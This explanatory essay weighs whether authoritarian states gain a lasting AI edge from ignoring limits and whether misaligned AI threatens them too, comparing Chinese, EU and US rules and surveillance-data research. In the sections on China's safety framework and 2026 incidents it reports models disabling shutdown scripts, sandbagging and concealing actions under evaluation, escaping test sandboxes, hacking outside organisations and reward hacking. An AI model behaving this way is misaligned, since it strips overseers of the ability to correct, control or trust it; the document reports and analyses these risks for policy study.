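# Do authoritarian states gain a lasting advantage by ignoring limits on AI, and does misaligned AI threaten them too?

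## What do the two sides claim?

Governments, companies and researchers disagree over whether a democracy can safely limit artificial intelligence (AI) if its authoritarian rivals might not do the same. Sceptics of limits expect those rivals to pull ahead and stay ahead. Their opponents answer that the most advanced systems may one day act outside anyone's control. Such systems, they argue, would endanger dictatorships as well as democracies, so even enemies have a reason to agree on limits. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates the American fear of losing to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030.

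An authoritarian regime is a government that competitive elections, independent courts and a free press cannot remove or effectively check. A constraint is any law, agreement or self-imposed rule that limits how people develop, release or use AI. China dominates the discussion because, according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, it is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. Conclusions about China may not apply to other authoritarian states, such as Russia or Saudi Arabia.

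### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, defines the frontier by what systems can do and sets no fixed threshold for size or training effort. It also counts specialised models, robots and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention) as frontier AI.

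Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers need to train models and run them for users. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. A laboratory short of chips can use distillation to get close to the most advanced models without repeating all the research.

A lead is how far one country's best AI is ahead of another's, usually measured in months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China at several months or more, but called such estimates uncertain. A country could hold a lead for years without gaining a lasting strategic advantage, which is superiority in power that rivals cannot undo by catching up, copying, sabotaging or forming alliances within a period that matters. The usual phrase in Washington is "decisive strategic advantage", which Transformer explains as the belief that whoever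 first builds AI with general, human-like abilities will seize lasting dominance.

Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and operators did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives an example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still navigated well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot because it had learned the wrong goal.

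Loss of control has a stricter and a looser meaning. Bengio's group reserves the term for AI that operates outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI agent that escapes its restrictions for a weekend might meet the European definition but would not meet the stricter one.

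### The case against restraint

The sceptical argument has five premises:

1. Democracies accept constraints on AI.
2. Authoritarian states do not.
3. Constraints slow the development or the use of AI.
4. The side that moves faster gains a lead.
5. The lead becomes lasting power.

If all five premises hold, a democracy that restrains itself alone hands lasting power to a dictatorship, but some premises are harder to defend than others. The first four establish only that restraint is a disadvantage, and a government might reasonably give up a few months of lead for safer systems. Premise 5 makes that disadvantage intolerable. Premise 2 is ambiguous, because a state may censor its chatbots strictly without restricting dangerous capabilities, and only constraints that slow AI down count for this argument.

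Politicians tend to go straight to premise 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). Five days later President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026), but neither man explained what winning would consist of.

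Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026 is the strongest recent statement of the case. It argues that more compute trains better models and allows more experiments, which is how laboratories discover better algorithms, so an advantage in hardware leads to an advantage in method. Once models do much of the work of building their successors, in this account, the side with the better models improves faster still. The paper cites an analysis of company roadmaps which projects that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

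Anthropic argues that better AI models could strengthen an authoritarian regime both militarily and at home. Its military could deploy new abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or steering drone swarms, within weeks of their appearance. At home, dictators have always depended on people to watch and arrest others, and some of those people refuse or defect. AI could do the watching instead, which Anthropic calls "automated repression".

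In one scenario for 2028, Washington stops chip smuggling and distillation, and American models lead China's by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Chinese models trail by a few months, but the Chinese state puts them to use faster than democracies do, so it gains more power than they do despite having slightly weaker AI.

Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario, and its theory fits the present poorly, because if compute matters as much as it claims, a hardware gap of that size should have produced a lead of more than several months. The company attributes the small lead to smuggled chips, rented data centres in Southeast Asia, and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. That may well be right, but it means that how long any lead lasts depends on whether the United States can stop the copying.

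The paper also does not support every premise. Anthropic attributes a lost lead to porous export controls and offers little evidence that safety rules would cause one, so premise 3 has little support. Its main evidence for premise 2 is that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results in 2025. That describes companies' voluntary practice and does not establish what the Chinese state requires. Anthropic also wants the lead partly for safety. It argues that if Chinese rivals were close behind, American firms would skip precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also objects to the word "race" because the competition has no finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

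### The case for shared restraint

The reply takes the same form:

1. Advanced AI may escape human control.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Every government wants to survive.
4. Rivals therefore share an interest in restraint.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, builds its case in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on "mutual self-interest". It argues that this is enough even if the rivals do not like or trust each other, because the Chinese Communist Party cares above all about staying in power and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank supposes that Beijing fears a model that an American laboratory rushes out under pressure from investors more than it fears a Chinese one. This is a plausible inference from how the party has treated other threats, but it does not show what Chinese leaders believe.

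A Chinese version appeared one day before Anthropic's paper. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing agrees with the sceptics that AI has major military implications and that no major power wants to fall behind. Xiao adds that AI may also cause systemic risks that one country cannot manage alone. One such risk, which doesn't require a machine takeover, is that as systems grow more autonomous and opaque, a government may mistake another country's technical malfunction for a deliberate attack and respond to it.

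The Center for American Progress, the American think tank, asks for more restraint than Xiao does. It wants the two governments to discuss pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Xiao asks for expert dialogue, channels for reporting incidents and joint work on safety testing, but doesn't mention slowing down. Xiao singles out cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the worry is mostly that people will misuse AI. Shared concern about AI risk is therefore broader than shared concern about loss of control.

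The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, also lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems among catastrophic risks that could threaten humanity's survival. It ranks misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing, and says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

Experts differ widely on how likely premise 1 is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. For control to fail, AI must be able to undermine oversight, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the access to do harm. In February 2026 the report's experts judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk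 of this kind. In July, according to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations. Both companies paused training and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. The incidents don't meet the strict definition of loss of control, because people regained it, but they weaken any claim that AI's tendency to undermine oversight exists only in laboratory demonstrations.

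### Obedient, uncontrolled and faulty AI

People who warn of dangerous AI in a dictatorship may mean that it obeys the dictator, obeys nobody, or does not work properly, and these dangers support different arguments.

AI that obeys a dictator does what its operator intends. It censors, watches and selects targets reliably. By the operator's standard it is perfectly aligned, and it is the thing that sceptics of restraint fear. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a wider definition of misalignment that includes conflict with the intentions of society as a whole. On that definition an obedient instrument of repression could count as misaligned, which is one source of the confusion.)

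AI that obeys nobody is also competent, but it pursues some other aim and may hide what it does or resist shutdown to keep pursuing it. Only this kind of AI fully supports the reply, because it threatens the ruler along with everyone else.

An AI can fail simply because it lacks the skill or information for its task, as when it cites a nonexistent court precedent or gives harmful medical advice. The report classes such failures as reliability problems, separate from loss of control and malicious use. They can do serious damage, and in a crisis between nuclear powers, the misreading Xiao describes could make an ordinary fault very dangerous. But a bad diagnosis in one hospital gives rival governments little reason to agree to joint restraint.

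Research that makes AI follow its operators more faithfully lowers the risk that it obeys nobody, but also makes it more useful to a dictator. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to publish their research on alignment and control, and thinks this could benefit the United States even if China does not reciprocate. People who fear automated repression more than rogue AI have reason to hesitate about sharing such research.

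### Holding both fears at once

The two arguments contradict each other less than their advocates suggest, because the sceptics object to one side holding back alone, while the reply concerns rivals holding back together. A government can believe both that it risks defeat if it limits AI alone and that a race without limits risks disaster.

Bessent appears to hold both views. The day he warned about China winning, he also ruled out a pause, saying the Chinese would not pause. Later that month he named uncontrolled agents among the major AI risks on which the two countries could agree, according to Reporter.gr's *Μπέσεντ*, a Greek report drawing on CNBC. By 10 November he was describing a US-China dialogue to guard against shared risks while the rivalry continued, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *AI slow down*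 (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as being in the same position, because he favours pacing but fears what China would do with the time.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about sequence. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when the United States has a large advantage, so it puts the lead first. The Center for American Progress wants to start talks at once because safety research lacks time most of all. The fear of authoritarian advantage and the fear of misaligned AI conflict only if the speed needed to keep the lead makes AI hard to control, in which case a government would have to decide which danger is greater.

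### Who profits from the race story?

Some critics regard talk of a race as lobbying, and Transformer has compiled examples. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun a vast project to build human-level AI and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before powerful models were released. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

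Anthropic cites competition with China to argue for tighter limits on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has cited it to argue for looser ones.

None of this shows that the story is false. A company that profits from a warning may still be right, and Transformer concedes that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. Its more telling objection concerns China's aims: the government's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention human-level general AI at all. If Beijing mainly wants useful applications, the two countries may not be racing for the same prize. That point stands or falls on Chinese documents and spending, whoever makes it. (The article also discloses that its publisher's main funder has close links with Anthropic.)

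Opponents of restraint also accuse its advocates of having a financial motive. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that it smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt by an established firm to use rules to hold back newer rivals. The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump called the industry's warnings a hoax. A financial motive on either side would not show that its argument is wrong.

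When an accuser has a motive, it is reasonable to ask for corroboration. Anthropic, for example, stands to gain when Washington punishes distillation, but it is not the only accuser. The Straits Times reported that the FBI and two other US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies belong to a government with its own stake in the contest, so their statement strengthens the charge but does not prove it.

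## Do authoritarian states really leave AI unconstrained?

China, at least, does constrain AI. A Chinese company must complete more government-required steps before launching a public chatbot than an American company must. Whether this disproves the premise that authoritarian states accept no constraints depends on what those steps check, because censorship alone does not restrict dangerous capabilities.

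Constraints on AI fall into three kinds. Content rules limit what AI may tell people, especially about politics. Product rules protect users and bystanders from everyday harms, such as fraud, voice cloning and companion chatbots that make teenagers dependent on them. Frontier safety rules deal with catastrophic misuse and loss of control over AI.

China controls content far more tightly than the United States or the European Union (EU) and has detailed product rules. Its officials and experts express considerable concern about frontier safety, but its law requires little of developers in that area. The EU requires more, while the United States has a handful of state laws and some voluntary federal arrangements.

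### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China has no general AI law. Its regulators have written separate measures for each technology as it spread, according to *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a Legal 500 guide. Measures on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and measures on synthetic media and generative AI followed in 2023. All are based on broader laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on most of the measures and supervises compliance.

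The generative AI measures matter most to laboratories. A company works through them roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether the measures apply. They cover services offered to the Chinese public and exempt research and development that the public cannot use.
2. It prepares the service. The training data must be lawful, and the company must protect personal information and prevent unlawful or discriminatory output. It also needs a complaints procedure, a way to correct faults and safeguards for minors.
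3. It asks whether the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. If so, it must file with the authorities and, where the rules call for one, complete a security assessment before launch.
4. After launch it labels what the AI generates, and the CAC supervises its compliance.

Political reach triggers step 3. A modest chatbot with a large audience has to file, while a much more capable model that stays inside a company's research department does not. American frontier laws instead usually select models by the amount of computation used in training.

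The tests have gaps, by the regulator's own account. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told state media that China urgently needed regular professional testing for contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' guardrails (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026, on China National Radio's website). Guardrails are the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. In the same report, a researcher at a state institute described the intended remedy, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

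### What the rules of 2025 and 2026 add

Since 1 September 2025, China has required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a label that users can see and an identifier hidden in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden identifier. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical details, which makes this one of China's most concrete AI rules. Labels help people recognise fakes, though traceable content probably also helps censors.

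China's rules on companion chatbots took effect in July 2026. Providers must make clear that the companion is an AI, guard against emotional dependence, protect minors and avoid manipulating users. A Hangzhou court has also held that an AI platform may share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable steps against it.

The ethics review measures of spring 2026 are the closest China has come to a binding frontier safety rule. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them jointly. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects in advance. Outside experts may also have to review high-risk work, including highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings and models with a large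 influence on public opinion. Unlike the generative AI measures, these rules cover research. Their weakness is that the organisation proposing a project usually reviews it through its own committee.

In May 2026, the CAC, China's economic planning agency and its industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Under the policy, developers must get better at noticing, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. A duty to improve is hard to enforce without a required level, but China has also begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would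 be the first in the world.

Some of the other changes constrain AI less than they appear to. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI ethics, risk prevention and supervision, but Legal 500 finds no detailed duties in it. The legislature put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 without publishing an official draft. Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a law that would license high-risk AI activities, but their text has no legal force.

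The Chinese authorities enforce their binding AI rules. In April 2026 the CAC began a nationwide campaign against companies that had skipped required filings, done poor security reviews, mishandled training data, omitted labels or spread false and harmful AI content. In June it opened a platform where the public can report violations. The market regulator has acted against businesses that trade on the names of well-known AI products. These actions concern content, consumers and paperwork, and nobody has reported a Chinese penalty for releasing a model that was too capable at something like cyberattacks.

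China chose to make filing compulsory, and other authoritarian states do not necessarily do the same. Leading Russian technology companies signed a voluntary code of AI ethics in 2021, and the United Arab Emirates published a charter of AI principles in 2024. Neither document works like China's filing system. China's requirements for developers are therefore poor evidence of what Russia or the Gulf states require.

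### Loss of control in the Chinese framework

China's fullest official account of loss of control comes from TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards. Under the CAC's guidance, it has published an AI safety framework every September since 2024. The first version described the danger as a distant possibility, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260 could not rule out that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and a principle of "preventing loss of control" to the framework.

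TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors at a growing pace. It calls for vigilance in case people become unable to predict or control the speed and direction of this process. It also warns that a model pursuing a goal may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

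The drafters support this with industry reports that some models changed or disabled their shutdown script, then carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores, much as in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. A separate passage describes agents that have a legitimate task but independently form the intention to launch a cyberattack.

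TC260 lists most of this behaviour among the technical defects of models, alongside made-up answers and unreliable safeguards. It treats AI that escapes human control altogether as a further risk to society. Listing the behaviour as a defect suggests that engineers can test for it and reduce it, which fits The Standard's observation that Chinese policymakers generally see AI as powerful but governable.

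The framework's appendix on agents applies the same approach. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, operators should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person should approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, operators should revoke its credentials and stop any processes still running. These are practical precautions against an agent that exceeds its authority, but they would help less against one that can deceive the person who approves its actions.

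Legal 500 describes the framework as not legally binding but credits it with influencing later measures and technical standards. Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the previous version a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. The framework is good evidence that people close to the regulator worry about losing control of AI, but much weaker evidence that the country's top leaders do. President Xi Jinping said at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", but that statement is compatible with almost any policy.

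The path from framework to rule is clearest for agents. TC260 adopted the principle of preventing loss of control in September 2025, the three agencies issued their agent policy eight months later, and a mandatory standard is now in preparation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 made agent safety and guardrails priorities for its 2026 standards work. This sequence makes it harder to dismiss the framework as propaganda for foreigners, though it doesn't prove that the framework caused the policy.

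The framework also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and proposes regulatory sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies have room to make and correct mistakes. It includes a trade grievance too, listing foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI on the grounds that a blocked supply of chips or software threatens Chinese systems. The framework reflects both a fear that technology will escape human control and a fear that it will escape the order of state and society. The OhmyNews commentator therefore draws too sharp a contrast by attributing the first fear to the United States and the second to China.

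### What Chinese laboratories do

Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments that go beyond the law. Seventeen signed commitments coordinated by an industry alliance, according to the state newspaper China Daily's account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A second, slightly expanded round in 2025 put a little more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, did not take part.

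Chinese developers' safety practices lagged behind their promises. Several Chinese companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, an international pledge by leading developers, but AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of them had fulfilled it. It described compliance elsewhere as patchy too. Anthropic also counted few Chinese laboratories with published safety evaluations. The main exception in China was the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing frontier risks and published the results of its own risk evaluations.

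Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported further activity in 2026: a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on cyber offence for Moonshot's Kimi models. DeepSeek worked on reward hacking by agents, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Safety researchers ask for measures like these, but announcements give little evidence of how well they work, so independent testing matters more.

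Concordia AI runs such tests on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report on the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform between the two reports, which may account for some of the rise. The results cover frontier models in general and don't show that Chinese ones are worse.

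In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, got past the sandbox, or isolated test environment, of the UK's AI Security Institute. American models had behaved in much the same way. One escape doesn't show how often a model misbehaves, but it suggests that Chinese developers face the same control problem as their American rivals and that following Chinese rules hasn't let them avoid it.

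China also has state-linked testers. One of them, the research institute CAICT, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, but reckless companies can choose not to register. To learn more than companies publish, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, surveyed them for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* about outside testing before release, the use of models inside the company and protection for whistleblowers. The index grades existential safety separately from current harms, which is useful in China's case because a company can follow every rule on harmful content and still have no plan for losing control of a model.

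The release of open-weight models is a harder test of China's priorities. Developers publish these models' parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. TC260 warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. Chinese companies still release some of their strongest models this way. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the state's tolerance of these releases that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

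A government that put catastrophic misuse first would probably have restricted such releases by now. Chinese developers can answer that openness also helps defenders. The model library Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Tang Jie, the founder of GLM's developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. This argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where defenders can repair software, and weaker for biological weapons, where an attacker may need to succeed only once.

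### What binds developers in democracies

American and European AI rules are more alike than the politics around them suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of the rules up to June 2026, finds the same four duties in most of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. *United States*, by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, gives a more recent account of the state laws, and Stijn Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* covers the EU. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains the agreement that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The table compares these constraints with their nearest Chinese equivalents.

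| Constraint | Legal force | What developers do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk, test them against attacks, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the models | Not compulsory under the Act itself |
| California S.B. 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Optional, but developers disclose whether they used one |
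| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours | Optional |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Binding, with audits from 2028 | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Independent audit every year |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Monitor abilities and alignment during training and use, with an internal team to check the controls | Outside auditor, whose reports go to a board committee |
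| Chinese ethics review | Binding since spring 2026 | Put AI projects before an ethics committee | Expert review for some high-risk projects |
| Chinese Framework 3.0 | Recommendation | Guard against deception, unauthorised access and other risks | Third-party verification and spot checks planned |

The EU's law has the widest reach, because it covers smaller models than the American state laws and counts large-scale manipulation and rights violations as risks. The state laws focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that an AI commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. They apply only to very large harms, with thresholds of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. None of these risk categories resembles the Chinese concern with ideological security.

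American companies have also fended off the strictest proposals. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a dangerous model, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that requirement. New York legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation after fierce opposition. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were the modest ones that matched existing industry practice. A developer that already publishes a safety framework has little more to do in California, so it is only weakly true that democracies accept constraints on AI.

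The White House accord adds promises about auditing, but no penalties and no agency to supervise compliance. Companies also do not have to publish their audit results (PYMNTS, *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*). Several bills before Congress would require audits, incident reports and testing before release, but none had become law by November 2026.

The US government can still act forcefully without a safety law. Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos in April 2026 because the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered a compulsory review of powerful models before release, but settled in June for a voluntary one. Five developers have agreements to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models early. On 12 June the government used an export control directive to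 block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. No Chinese order of comparable force against a frontier model has come to light. The American order restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to make them safer.

### Whose safety do China's rules protect?

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that China's rules protect the Party rather than humanity. The filing system supports that view, because it singles out services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The enforcement campaign, which targeted false information and missing labels, and the state's tolerance of open-weight releases support it too. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models endangered China's critical infrastructure, but worry about a foreign threat can justify a faster Chinese programme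 as easily as a safer one.

The objection is right about China's priorities, but protecting the Party can also protect everyone else. An AI agent that ignores its operator's instructions will also ignore the Party's. The agent policy and the planned agent standard would be useful to any government, whatever the motives of the officials who wrote them. Tse says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Giving these risks low priority is still a serious weakness if the danger arrives quickly. China's binding rules would do little to stop a company from releasing a politically obedient model that was very good at writing malware.

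The sceptics' argument also depends on authoritarian states restraining AI less than democracies do, in a way that affects the speed of frontier development. Under today's rules, that difference is small. None of the Chinese, European or American rules in the table limits how capable a model a company may train. The European duties are stricter than China's, but they apply mainly to models that reach the market. In the United States, where most frontier developers work, the binding rules mainly require companies to write and publish plans and to report accidents. China's filing system may delay a public launch more than California's law does.

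The imbalance could become large if democracies limited the pace of AI development, because no published Chinese rule commits China to slow down too. Premise 2 is therefore a prediction about how Beijing would respond to new limits, and today's rules provide little evidence for or against it.

China's rules may not constrain secret projects. Its generative AI measures exempt research that the public cannot use, so a state laboratory could train a dangerous model without filing anything. The ethics rules formally cover research, but outsiders cannot check whether a secret project went before a committee. The government could also exempt any project, and military work follows separate rules.

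The EU has a similar gap. Huijts finds that its duties generally do not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market, even though several of the incidents of 2026 happened during tests. An American or European government could also run a secret programme, but it would be more likely to be discovered. Most of the Western frameworks that CSIS compared protect whistleblowers, and a journalist or a court can pursue what an employee reveals. A Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project could not count on that protection or follow-up. China's published rules are good evidence of what it demands from companies that serve the public, but not of what the state allows itself to do.

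## Does authoritarian rule help or hinder AI development?

Authoritarian rule could speed up AI development even in a country with strict safety rules, or slow it even in a country with none. The political system and the safety rules are separate, though debates about restraint often treat them as one. A police force that buys facial-recognition software gives AI companies revenue and data, and it could keep buying even if its government adopted every safety test the EU requires for frontier models. Abolishing those tests would not give a democracy a police state's archive of surveillance video.

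Dropping safety rules can speed up AI development only by as much as those rules slowed it down. A democracy could also help some of its AI companies by relaxing privacy and copyright law, while still requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

### Surveillance as a source of demand and data

In *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* (The Strategist, 2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a possible authoritarian advantage in AI. Authoritarian governments buy a lot of facial recognition to watch their populations and suppress dissent. Their contractors get access to government data, such as street video, and can use it to train products for private customers. Zhang adds that companies in China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) face laxer enforcement of privacy and copyright law than Western companies do. She says the EU has effectively banned facial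 recognition in public spaces, with narrow exceptions.

Tim Hwang, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that authoritarian states may be able to force people to adopt a technology. He wants democracies to fund methods that need less real-world data, which would shrink the authoritarian advantage without copying it. The University of Bremen describes a study that treats surveillance data as a state subsidy to AI research. The subsidy exists only if the state hands over large amounts of data.

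Only some of these advantages depend on dictatorship. A government that answers to voters and courts would struggle to film its critics on the same scale, but any government can enforce copyright loosely.

### What police contracts did for Chinese companies

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether government data helps contractors build commercial products. They matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies with almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and found that 1,095 of the companies had won at least one. They then counted the software that each company registered with the industry ministry.

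The economists could not see how much data a contractor received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person in the prefecture (an administrative area below the province) where the public security agency awarded the contract. They called a contract data-rich if the prefecture had more cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce otherwise.

A contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not isolate the effect of data. The economists therefore compared the growth in output after a data-rich first contract with the growth after a data-scarce one:

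$$y_{it}=\sum_T \beta_{1T}T_{it}Data_i+\sum_T \beta_{2T}T_{it}+\alpha_t+\gamma_i+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here *y* is the total number of commercial products that company *i* has released by half-year *t*. *T* marks the number of half-years before or after the company's first contract, and *Data* equals 1 if that contract was data-rich. α removes shocks common to all companies, γ removes fixed differences between them, and ε is the remaining error. β₁ is the extra output that follows a data-rich contract.

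After three years, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than would be expected with data-scarce contracts, an increase of 20.2% on their earlier level. They had also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9%, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. The two groups' trends did not differ before the contracts. The result held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, excluded contracts from a company's home province, or counted only major releases.

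The extra data explains only part of what contractors gained. Companies with data-scarce contracts also released an estimated 5.8 more commercial software products over the three years afterwards, about three times the additional gain from a data-rich contract. The split between commercial and government software is rough, because the program that sorted products by intended customer had a median accuracy of 72%.

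### Unrest, surveillance and innovation

Police use cameras against burglars as well as protesters, so a data-rich contract may not have a political purpose. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked at purchases that followed unrest, using a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, threats and political demands in China between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), public security purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

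Unrest and purchases might share a cause, such as rapid economic growth. The economists therefore repeated the estimate using only the unrest they could predict from local weather and unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Prefectures that had already bought more police AI also saw less unrest in weather that usually encourages it, while AI bought by banks, schools and other public bodies made no such difference.

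Companies that won their first police contract after a quarter of high unrest released about 10 more products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were commercial. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies whose first contract came from another kind of public body after similar unrest. This effect is large in relative terms, but few companies exported, and the economists found only 176 export deals in the whole industry.

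The size of the gain depends on the comparison. When Beraja and colleagues compared police contracts with other government contracts awarded after unrest, the gain was still about 10 products. When they also controlled for company and contract size, it fell to about 4 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. An estimate based on predicted unrest was also about 4, but was precise enough to rule out zero. Political purchases probably encourage innovation, but the 48.6% figure is at the high end of the estimates.

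The economists do not claim that Chinese AI depends mainly on repression. They describe the products as small inventions rather than breakthroughs, and they could not check whether the boom in facial recognition drew money or engineers away from other kinds of AI.

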